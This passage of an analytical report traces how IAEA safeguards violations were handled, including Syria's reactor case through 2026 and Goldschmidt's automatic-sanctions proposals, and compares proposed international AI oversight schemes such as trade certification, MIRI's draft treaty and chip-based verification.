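The case had begun in September 2007, when Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir al-Zor in eastern Syria. The agency knew nothing about a reactor there. Syria had cleared and levelled the site by the end of October 2007, and the United States did not brief the agency until April 2008, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2012).

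Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the weapons Israel had used, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. It maintained that the building was a non-nuclear military site but provided no supporting documents. It also refused to discuss three other places the agency thought were connected to the building.

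In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board accepted this and reported Syria to the Security Council. The Board's resolution, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (IAEA, 2011), also noted the Director General's regret that governments had not shared their information in time and that force had been used before the agency could establish the facts.

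The Council took no action. Russia argued that a site that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. A diplomat from a country that had abstained told Crail that "if there ever was a threat, it was destroyed by the Israelis". Others thought "very likely" was too weak a basis for a referral and disliked the agency's use of foreign intelligence.

Some former officials thought the agency should have demanded a special inspection. Olli Heinonen, who led the Syrian investigation until 2010, said this would have made the case clearer. If Syria had refused, the Board would have had an undeniable breach, as it did with North Korea in 1993. But China and Russia voted against the referral, so a stronger case might still have failed in the Security Council.

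The airstrike removed the immediate danger. Its defenders add that Islamic State later seized territory in the area, where an operating reactor would have been a serious hazard. But if Israel or the United States had told the agency first, inspectors could have asked to see an intact building, though Syria might have refused and finished the reactor.

After the referral, Syria offered another visit to the bombed site but attached conditions and still would not discuss the three related places. The agency rejected the offer. In February 2012 Syria said it would reply in detail later, citing the security situation as the country slid into civil war.

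### Behind the walls in Damascus

President Bashar al-Assad's government let inspectors take samples from the three related sites in 2024. Samples from one site contained many uranium particles, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and in June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, agreed to give the agency unrestricted access.

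On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the agency about nuclear material at a site inspectors had never seen. Rafael Grossi visited on 17 and 18 August. He and the government agreed to complete an inspection of the material and continue excavating the bombed reactor on a set timetable, according to *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues* (Hadawe, 2026). Grossi would report to the Board at its next meeting.

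Inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material at the newly declared site outside Damascus, Grossi said (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). US officials had described the material as yellowcake (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*), but inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*).

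Syria had roughly enough uranium fuel to load a reactor like North Korea's small one at Yongbyon, which holds about 50 tonnes. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) said the Syrian reactor was the same gas-cooled, graphite type. Excavators uncovered cooling equipment that matched a reactor, and the IAEA established that Syria had made the fuel itself. The agency also linked another location to planned reprocessing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

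Given the reactor, its fuel and the reprocessing plans, a weapons programme is much more likely than a civilian one. Grossi said the reactor's design was very efficient for making bomb material, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

The Board declared on 9 September that Syria was no longer in noncompliance (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). Four Arab states had proposed the resolution, and no member objected. On the same day, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council.

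Syria had submitted the missing declarations and put the uranium under safeguards, so the Board had good grounds to end the finding. But the excavation was still going on, and Britain wanted to know where the material had come from, according to *Syria* (Farrey, 2026). Syria had also not yet brought an Additional Protocol into force.

Iran still objected to how the agency had handled the case between 2008 and 2011. *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, argued that conclusions should not rest solely on satellite images, information from other governments and unproven inferences. It also said a senior agency official had acknowledged that past attacks had impeded access in Syria. The second complaint has some merit, although Syria had also bulldozed the site. However, the excavation confirmed the agency's 2011 judgement.

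### Why the four governments cooperated

Syria offers the closest comparison between a government that resisted and one that cooperated, because Assad's government and its successor had the same safeguards agreement and faced the same Board finding. Assad's government gave inspectors very little for thirteen years after the finding, while the new government resolved the main questions within two years of taking power. The new government wanted foreign recognition and help with rebuilding, and, like Romania's in 1992, it could blame the violations on a ruler it had replaced.

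Cooperation sometimes began under outside pressure or new obligations. American and Israeli officials had been watching the hidden site near Damascus for two years before Syria declared it, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Libya was under sanctions, and South Korea had accepted new reporting duties. Outside pressure can help a government decide to disclose its past, but the Board's finding alone did not lead Syria to do so.

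The agency still did work that other governments could not easily have done themselves. Its inspectors measured the material and checked the new accounts, so other countries did not have to rely on the word of Libya, Syria or a foreign intelligence service. The Board also kept Syria's case open until a government was willing to resolve it.

These four cases were easier than those of Iraq, North Korea and Iran because none of the four governments had to give up a working means of making a bomb that it still wanted to keep. The experiments in Romania and South Korea were tiny and had ended years earlier. Israel had destroyed Syria's reactor before it could make plutonium, and Libya was far from producing weapons-grade uranium.

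## What decided the outcomes, and proposals to make penalties automatic

Iraq and Libya lost their weapons programmes, North Korea built an arsenal, and inspectors cannot say where Iran's highly enriched uranium is. The official response took anywhere from weeks to more than a decade, so some former officials have proposed making parts of it automatic.

### Where the delays occurred

| Case | First evidence to finding | Finding to referral | Referral to binding Council action | Result |
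|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 2 months | Same day | 1 month | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Romania, 1992 | About 2 months | Same day | None | Settled; the work had already ended |
| North Korea, 1993 | About 9 months | Same day | 13 years 6 months | Plutonium freeze from 1994 to 2002 |
| North Korea, 2003 | Under 2 months | Same day | 3 years 8 months | Nuclear test in 2006, then an arsenal |
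| Libya, 2004 | Under 3 months | Same day | None | Libya gave up its programme |
| Iran, 2005–06 | 37 months | 4 months | 6 months | Enrichment grew until the 2015 deal |
| Syria, 2011 | About 38 months | Same day | None | A new government settled the case in 2026 |
| Iran, 2025–26 | About 6 years | 15 months | None by early December 2026 | Inspectors lost track of the uranium |

The starting points are partly a matter of judgement. For Iraq, the starting point is when inspections began in May 1991. For North Korea, there are two, the plutonium results of mid-1992 and the broken seals of December 2002. For Romania and Libya, it is the government's own admission, and for Syria, it is the American briefing of April 2008. For Iran, there are again two, the exile group's disclosure of August 2002 and the uranium particles of 2019. The table leaves out the years before anyone noticed, about 18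 in Iran's case.

Iran's first referral came about 42 months after the disclosure. Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, dates the first binding order to Iran to December 2006, but the Council's July 2006 demand was already binding. The last row excludes snapback, which restored older sanctions a year before the second referral.

With Iran, most of the delay came before the Board of Governors made a finding. With North Korea, the Board acted quickly but the Security Council did not, so a deadline for the Board would have changed nothing. Faster action by the Council could not have helped with Iran in 2003 because the Council had no report to act on.

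Findlay writes that the Board hesitates because its members dislike reporting a fellow member and find it easier to ask for more inspections and another report. Findlay adds that they may prefer to keep a case in Vienna rather than hand it to the Security Council, where one veto can block action.

### Testing the explanations

Detection did not determine which countries ended up with nuclear weapons. North Korea now has dozens of warheads, although inspectors caught its false declaration within about two months. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme for most of a decade, but Iraq ended with no weapons. Detection still matters because nobody can respond to a breach they don't know about.

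Agreement among the Security Council's permanent members fits the cases better. They were united against Iraq in 1991, while China resisted effective sanctions on North Korea until 2017. Goldschmidt says China feared that North Korea's government would collapse, sending hundreds of thousands of refugees across the border and leaving China next to a unified Korea allied with the United States. He accepts these concerns as legitimate but blames China's position for much of the outcome.

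But unity alone was not enough. The Security Council voted 15 to 0 for two rounds of sanctions on Iran, but Iran kept adding centrifuges. Russia and China had agreed to those sanctions partly because the measures were narrow.

How much a state had to lose may explain some of the outcomes. Libya wanted to escape sanctions, and Iran negotiated seriously after its oil exports fell by more than half. But Iraq hid its main centrifuge site for four years under a far harsher embargo. In practice, a state's dependence on trade matters only if its trading partners are willing to cut it off. North Korea depended on trade, mainly with China, which for years would not use that leverage.

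The threat of force has a mixed record. It helped get inspectors back into Iraq in 2002 and may have hurried Libya's decision to give up its nuclear weapons program. In Iran, attacks ended most inspections. Iran told the agency in November 2026 that it could not discuss resuming them amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" from the US president, according to the Associated Press. A threat gives a government a reason to admit inspectors only if the government believes that admitting them will prevent an attack. Governments have had less reason to believe this since Iraq was invaded while it was admitting inspectors.

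Every party to the NPT can leave, but only North Korea has announced that it was doing so. The right to leave therefore cannot explain much about the outcomes on its own, though it gives a government something to bargain with. PressTV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) reported that Iranian calls to reconsider membership grew in late 2026, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader. Rafael Grossi said he did not think leaving would be wise, according to Haberler's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, İran'da NPT'den çekilme çağrılarını akıllıca bulmadı* (2026).

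Eight rows covering six states are too few to separate five explanations, especially when several of the factors changed together. The explanation that best fits the cases is that outcomes depended on whether the government still wanted its programme and, if it did, whether the countries able to hurt that government agreed to do so in time. In Romania, Libya and post-Assad Syria, the government no longer wanted the programme, and the agency could settle the case without Council sanctions.

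### The states that never appear in the table

A list of violators leaves out governments that considered building a bomb and decided against it, so it cannot show how often the system works. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters 15 of them, and sanctions then stop one of the five that go ahead. Anyone who studies only the sanctions that were imposed will see a success rate of 20%, although the policy as a whole has stopped 16 of the 20 governments, or 80%.

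Nooruddin (2002) found evidence of this problem in economic sanctions generally. He estimated two linked equations, one for whether a country imposes sanctions and one for whether they succeed. The unmeasured factors that made sanctions more likely also made them less likely to work. Researchers therefore observe sanctions disproportionately in hard cases.

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new set of cases of US nonproliferation sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. New American laws made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. Miller found that sanctions since then have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them.

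The effect of penalties depended on how much a state relied on the United States for trade and security. States with a lot to lose mostly stayed away from nuclear weapons, so the governments that tried to get them and were punished were the isolated ones. Nicholas Miller of Brown University counts nearly a dozen countries that started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple in the decades after.

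The finding about existing programmes has an exception. In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller argues from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat can stop a programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Such a government learns something new from the threat, whereas a government that expected sanctions has already decided to accept them.

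Other scholars largely accept Miller's case. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) is a set of reviews of his later book. Matthew Fuhrmann writes there that the book implies there would be far more than nine nuclear powers today without American policy. Julia Macdonald is also persuaded but warns that other things changed at the same time. In the mid-1970s exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive technology, so fewer programmes might have started even without the threat of sanctions.

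In the same roundtable, Andrew Coe objects that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. Coe and Jane Vaynman had argued in 2015 that if Washington let its friends build bombs, Moscow would let its own friends do the same. Neither superpower would gain much of an advantage, and both would lose influence over their allies, so they did better by cooperating to stop everyone. If Coe is right, the deterrence Miller measured relied partly on great-power agreement and may weaken as Russia and China protect states under sanctions. Miller (2019) himself recommended steps to help keep sanctions a viable tool.

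This research concerns American sanctions and does not isolate the effect of IAEA inspections. But a threat of punishment needs some way of finding out who deserves it. As a rough sketch, the cost a government should expect from cheating is:

expected cost = chance of detection × chance of a response × damage from that response

If inspectors have a 60% chance of detecting a covert nuclear programme, and other governments then have a 50% chance of responding, the cheating state has a 30% chance of being punished. Halving the chance of a response reduces that to 15%, as would halving the chance of detection. Better inspections can therefore lose much of their deterrent value if the Security Council is deadlocked. In a 2009 Carnegie Endowment publication, Goldschmidt concluded that the prospect of early detection and a swift response was no longer credible enough to deter cheating.

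Inspection can also make compliant states less secure. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely save the expense of an arms race by negotiating its outcome in advance. They argue that monitoring is the main obstacle, because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal what an enemy would need to attack. Iran's secrecy about its new plant at Isfahan fits this argument.

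Vaynman has since argued that political change inside a country can make an agreement possible. Rivals who expect each other to cheat may then take a calculated risk if they get intensive verification. The 2015 Iran deal roughly followed this course after Hassan Rouhani's election, although Iran was also under pressure from sanctions.

### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt wanted the Security Council to agree on a response before anyone knew which state would be involved, so that a response would be more likely. He thought governments would argue less about a general rule than about a friend or an enemy. He chose the Council because he expected any attempt to amend the NPT or the model safeguards agreements to fail. Goldschmidt (2008) thought such an attempt would fail mainly because non-nuclear states were frustrated by the lack of progress on disarmament.

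Goldschmidt's draft resolution of 2008 would apply to any state the agency reported for noncompliance. It has three steps:

1. The Council orders the state to give inspectors much wider access. The Director General reports within 60 days on whether it has done so.
2. If it has not, the Council orders it to suspend all uranium conversion, enrichment and reprocessing, including research. The Director General reports again within 60 days.
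3. If the state still refuses, the Council orders all countries to stop supplying it with military equipment and to end military cooperation.

The third step could come about four months after the first. By comparison, the Council did not ban major arms sales to Iran until June 2010, nearly five years after the Board's first finding. Goldschmidt chose a military penalty because it would not harm the population.

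A "Temporary Complementary Protocol" attached to the resolution would provide the wider access. Inspectors could enter a site within 24 hours, record interviews, take photographs and examine original documents. The state would have to justify rejecting an inspector, and the Director General would decide whether to accept its reasons. These powers would end once the Board confirmed the open questions were resolved.

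Goldschmidt based these powers on the agency's difficulties in Iran. Inspectors asked to visit the Kalaye Electric workshop in February 2003. In March, Iran let them into part of it but said it had no keys to one building. Iran gave full access in May but did not allow samples until August, after considerable alterations to the site. Even the Additional Protocol would not have fully solved this, because at undeclared locations it lets inspectors take only environmental samples at first, and the results can take months.

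By 2018 Goldschmidt had changed the order of the steps, so that the state would have to stop all fuel-cycle work immediately, at the same time as it granted wider access. If it did not comply within 60 days, the Council would meet to adopt sanctions. The proposal did not fix their severity in advance, and the permanent members would keep their vetoes.

Even the 2008 version is not fully automatic. The Council would promise to adopt a resolution at each step, but it would still have to vote, and a permanent member could break the promise. Snapback is stronger in this respect because the old sanctions return without a new vote.

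Goldschmidt believes the Board would most likely have reported Iran in November 2003 if the resolution had existed before that year. Iran could not have offered to suspend its work in exchange for avoiding a referral, because the Council would already have required a suspension. At the time, Iran had no working conversion plant and no operating enrichment plant at Natanz, so a suspension would have prevented much more than it could in 2006.

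But automatic penalties might have made the Board even more reluctant to make a finding, because members who wanted to protect the European negotiations would have had another reason to wait.

A "temporary" halt could also last for years, because it would continue until the agency could conclude that all the state's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Findlay notes that reaching this conclusion took many years even for Australia and Canada, which cooperated fully. A government that expected such a long halt might refuse from the start, as Iran did in 2006.

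### States that leave the treaty

Goldschmidt proposed a second standing resolution to cover withdrawal from the NPT. The 2009 version covered only states that gave notice of withdrawal after the agency had found them in noncompliance. Those states would have to surrender material and equipment they had received under safeguards.

The 2018 version covers any withdrawal. It keeps the right to withdraw but declares a withdrawal notice a threat to international peace. The Council would meet at once to decide which sanctions should start when the withdrawal took effect. Each of the five permanent members would also state that it did not intend to veto those sanctions if it were the only one of the five opposed.

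This pledge would not be legally binding. It would discourage a lone veto, like the one Russia cast in March 2024 against the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea, but would not cover a joint veto, like the one Russia and China cast over Iran in September 2026.

Goldschmidt also wanted inspections to continue after a state withdrew from the NPT. Unlike comprehensive agreements, the older type of agreement, which covers individual facilities, stays in force after withdrawal. He proposed that states sign such agreements now for their enrichment and reprocessing plants. These would take effect only if the comprehensive agreement ended, so they would add little cost or paperwork.

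The Council took a weaker step in 2009, when Resolution 1887 urged exporting countries to require continued safeguards on the equipment and material they sell. The resolution is not binding and does not cover what a state makes for itself, which would have included most of North Korea's programme. Goldschmidt's agreements would also cover domestic plants. They could not keep inspectors inside a plant against a government's will, but a state that expelled inspectors would be breaking an agreement that still applied after it left the treaty.

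### Why the Council has not adopted the proposals

The central objection to fully automatic penalties is that the real decision would pass from the Security Council to the IAEA Board in Vienna. Christopher Ford, a former US official who attended the Board's meetings on Iran, set out this objection in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"* (2009). The Council can normally act only if no permanent member vetoes the measure. Under a fully automatic system, the penalties would take effect unless the permanent members agreed to stop them. Ford saw no reason why Russia and China would give up their power to protect a state such as Iran. The Soviet Union had refused a similar demand from Baruch in 1946.

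Ford also distrusted the Board. He had watched it argue for more than three years over reporting Iran to the Security Council, and he expected the arguments to get worse if its findings triggered penalties. This concern applies less to Goldschmidt's 2018 version, in which the Council still votes on sanctions. But leaving the permanent members more control also means the proposal does less to limit their veto.

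He also argued that if penalties end once a state corrects its breach, a government could build a secret plant, declare it after getting caught and keep it, so it would lose little by cheating. Goldschmidt's plan partly addresses this by barring the state from running any enrichment plant until inspectors have checked its whole programme. The state could still keep the plant and the knowledge it had gained.

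Ford thought the law was a smaller obstacle. He found no persuasive reason why the Council could not set rules for a future case. Goldschmidt points to resolutions of 2001 and 2004 that required all states to combat terrorism and keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. Those resolutions are only a partial precedent, because they did not commit the Council to punishing a particular government later.

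Bennett Ramberg, another former US official, suggested a much harsher timetable, which Ford quotes. A state that resisted correction would lose all international trade in the third week and commercial flights in the fifth, then face a blockade in the seventh and military action in the ninth. This schedule would leave almost no time for negotiation and would commit governments to a war before they knew which country they would be fighting.

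Ford thought the Council might accept the most modest part of Goldschmidt's plan, which would give inspectors extra powers and keep safeguards in force after a state withdraws from the NPT, but he did not expect this soon. Even that part would require Russia and China to let a resolution pass.

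## Proposals for an international AI agency and how they would enforce limits

Since 2023, technology companies, researchers and the UN Secretary-General have proposed international bodies to control the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often modelled on the IAEA. The comparison has some practical basis, because companies train these systems on thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could count and monitor somewhat as they do uranium. The proposals differ most over what should happen to a government that breaks the rules.

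### The first calls for an IAEA for AI

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They suggested that an international authority should oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether the systems met safety standards and restrict their use.

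On paper, the proposal goes further than the IAEA's powers, since the IAEA cannot limit how much uranium a state enriches. But the three did not say what the penalty for refusing an inspection would be or who would declare a breach. They suggested that companies could start by following such rules voluntarily and that individual countries could then enforce them. They also doubted that anyone could stop superintelligence, because even a global surveillance regime might fail.

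UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed a similar agency the same year, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The paper noted that few people had tried to draft a concrete proposal. It offered treaty text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Penalties through trade

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed that countries punish violations by restricting trade. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that met agreed standards and regulators able to enforce them.

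A country might, for example, have to license every AI model trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and every data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies directly, which would reassure governments worried that international inspectors might pass their companies' secrets to rivals.

If a country did not meet the standards, the organisation would withhold its certificate. Certified countries would then ban imports of products that relied on AI from that country, and could also stop selling it chips. They would do this under their own laws, so the penalty would not depend on a vote in the Security Council.

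Civil aviation already works similarly. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees the safety of its airlines, but it cannot ground their planes. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight does not meet the UN agency's standards. Governments that want access to large markets therefore have a strong reason to comply.

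Under a stricter version of the scheme, a country could keep its own certificate only if it wrote these trade bans into law. The penalty for a violation would then apply by default, and governments that wanted to spare an ally would have to get the rules changed. Usually, governments that want to punish a violation have to organise a joint response, and each is tempted to leave the burden to others.

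A country could leave by giving up its certificate, but it would lose market access. A large economy might leave anyway. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, others could drop the stricter rule, or the whole arrangement could end.

The scheme also excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence work, so it would not cover a secret state project. The proposal leaves open whether the organisation would be a UN body, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups. Setting it up would be difficult because powerful countries disagree about regulating AI, whereas the nuclear-weapon states shared an interest in stopping others from getting the bomb.

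### Licences and a conditional pause

*A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Its first phase would ban AI systems that improve other AI, as well as those that can escape the environment they run in. Developers would need a licence for any model above a certain size. National agencies would enforce the rules, backed by an international treaty. This arrangement could work against a company that broke its own country's law. A government that does not want to restrain its companies is a harder case, and the first phase covers it in much less detail than it covers the bans.

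*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield and two colleagues, proposes a treaty that would put models above a threshold of computing power under international oversight. Development would pause only if AI safety institutes, the bodies that test advanced models, judged the risks unacceptable. The authors' summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, lists people losing control of an AI system among these risks. Technical staff would thus make the finding that diplomats make on the IAEA's Board. But many of these institutes belong to governments, which could still put pressure on them.

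### A draft treaty that permits military action

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, has published a much more detailed plan. Its researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

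The treaty would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence. The ban would have covered some leading models of the time, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Developers would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

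Countries would also have 120 days to move all large groups of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. A group would count as large if it had more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit supports the limit on training, because smaller groups of chips would take too long to reach the banned level:

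time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them running constantly at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

Better training methods would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, it would be 1/81 of the original number, and the two-year job would take about nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would protect whistleblowers.

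The draft also avoids arguments about intentions by having the coalition presume that any developer that exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The IAEA has no comparable rule for a state that enriches uranium far beyond its civilian needs.

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that did not settle the matter, an Executive Council could order an inspection. The country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Such searches might have caught the convoy that Iraq sent out of the back gate in 1991. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

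At first, the United States and China would be the council's only members, and it could order an inspection only if both agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, which no single country can do on the IAEA's Board. Both would probably also have to agree before the council could declare a breach, since the draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions. To compensate, each would run its own intelligence-based checks and receive everything the coalition's technical staff collected.

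The council could penalise a country by ordering closer monitoring, making it give up chips or calling for sanctions. It could also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

A member could take such action without waiting for the council's recommendation if it had "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the coalition, was developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Force would be a last resort, normally after sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker would have to announce its target and the conditions under which it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards.

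The draft avoids the veto by letting each government enforce the treaty alone. But a government that attacked another to enforce the treaty would itself judge the evidence. If that government were the United States or China, it could probably block a later ruling against itself. If the attacked country had not joined the treaty, it would not have promised to refrain from retaliating.

A country could withdraw from the agreement on the same grounds as under the NPT, but it would have to give twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment under supervision. Other members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence.

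A government determined to leave might refuse to give up its chips. The paper mentions stronger options that are not in its draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Countries could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

The authors acknowledge that existing chips would leave a rule-breaker with a short breakout time. If countries destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They decided against this because they want people to keep using today's AI, and they are optimistic that monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

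### Sabotage without an agency

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes another form of enforcement. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain overwhelming military superiority through it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the threat of mutual destruction that deters nuclear war.

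Each country would rely on its own spies to spot a dangerous project. It could then start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply and, if these failed, bomb the site. Enforcement would not depend on a treaty that a country could leave or a vote that another could veto.

One objection is that a government might not know when to act, because it can easily see a large data centre but not what the centre is for or how far its work has progressed. It might wait for proof and act too late, or act on suspicion and attack a harmless project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour more transparency between rivals, including inspections, to reduce such mistakes. This would bring back part of an international agency's job, and rivals would have to agree to it.

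Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, because the developer could keep copies of its model elsewhere and its researchers would still know how to build another. Supporters can reply that the attacker could strike again, and that the threat is meant to deter governments from starting such projects. That reply is weaker once a country has spread its work across many protected sites.

The greatest danger is that an attack could start a war between nuclear powers. The paper recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres far from cities so that strikes would kill fewer people. It also argues that the danger exists whether or not anyone adopts its strategy, because governments can already sabotage one another's projects. This is a fair point, but a government might still hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed rival, and the rival might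 count on that hesitation.

The three main designs compare with the nuclear system as follows:

| System | Inspection | Finding of a breach | Referral | Penalty | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA and NPT | Nuclear material and facilities | Majority vote of the Board, with no veto | To the Security Council | Sanctions or force, unless a permanent member vetoes them | Three months' notice |
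| Trager and colleagues | National AI laws and regulators | The organisation withholds a certificate | None | Bans on AI imports and chip exports | Loss of certificate and market access |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, training and research | Executive Council, probably by consensus | Members may appeal to the Security Council | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage or military strikes | Twelve months' notice; must give up large groups of chips |
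| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Mainly each country's spies | Each country decides for itself | None | Sabotage, then military strikes | No treaty to leave |

### Where governments stand

Governments have not agreed to anything close to these designs. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It sets no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

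Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also called for an international initiative to keep the most advanced AI under human control.

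Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology, and he called for common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted countries to build on two existing UN initiatives, a dialogue open to every country and a scientific panel that gives them shared evidence, but neither is an inspection body.

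The US government has favoured a looser approach. In September 2026, President Donald Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for AI development to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. The draft treaty could not take effect without the United States, and the trade scheme would be much weaker without access to the American market as a reward.

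## What the nuclear record implies for an AI agency

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have to detect a breach, decide that it was one, and get governments to respond in time to stop or undo it. Large groups of AI chips may be easier to track than uranium. Most of the later steps look harder for AI, because a developer can train a model within weeks and nobody can be sure of confiscating every copy.

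### Counting chips

Developers of the most powerful models need chips, data, algorithms, skilled staff and electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares these resources and concludes that chips are the most practical to account for. Thousands of advanced chips take up far more space than an algorithm or a dataset, and they have far fewer other uses than electricity.

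Chips also come from fewer places than nuclear material. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that this makes chips much easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. An agency could in principle record chips as they left the factory and ask each later owner to account for them. The IAEA starts full accounting only after uranium has been purified, which is partly why Iraq's purchases of ore concentrate gave so little warning.

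Chips missing from an agency's records would be harder to find than uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with radiation detectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adds that AI has no obvious equivalent of the particles that enrichment plants scatter. Inspectors used such traces to expose false declarations in North Korea and Iran. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an AI Frontiers article by the security researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, cites reports that smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China.

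In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. The closest match to a nuclear inventory would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory and cooling systems. Krawec rates this as unlikely for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists. However, researchers could build a public database of company announcements, patents and shipping records without any government's consent.

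The IAEA's record suggests that an AI agency could monitor declared data centres closely but might miss one that a violator built in secret. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq was preparing to do so in 1990. However, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Brundage expects that tracking the ten largest data centres would be feasible, but that tracking the top hundred would be much harder.

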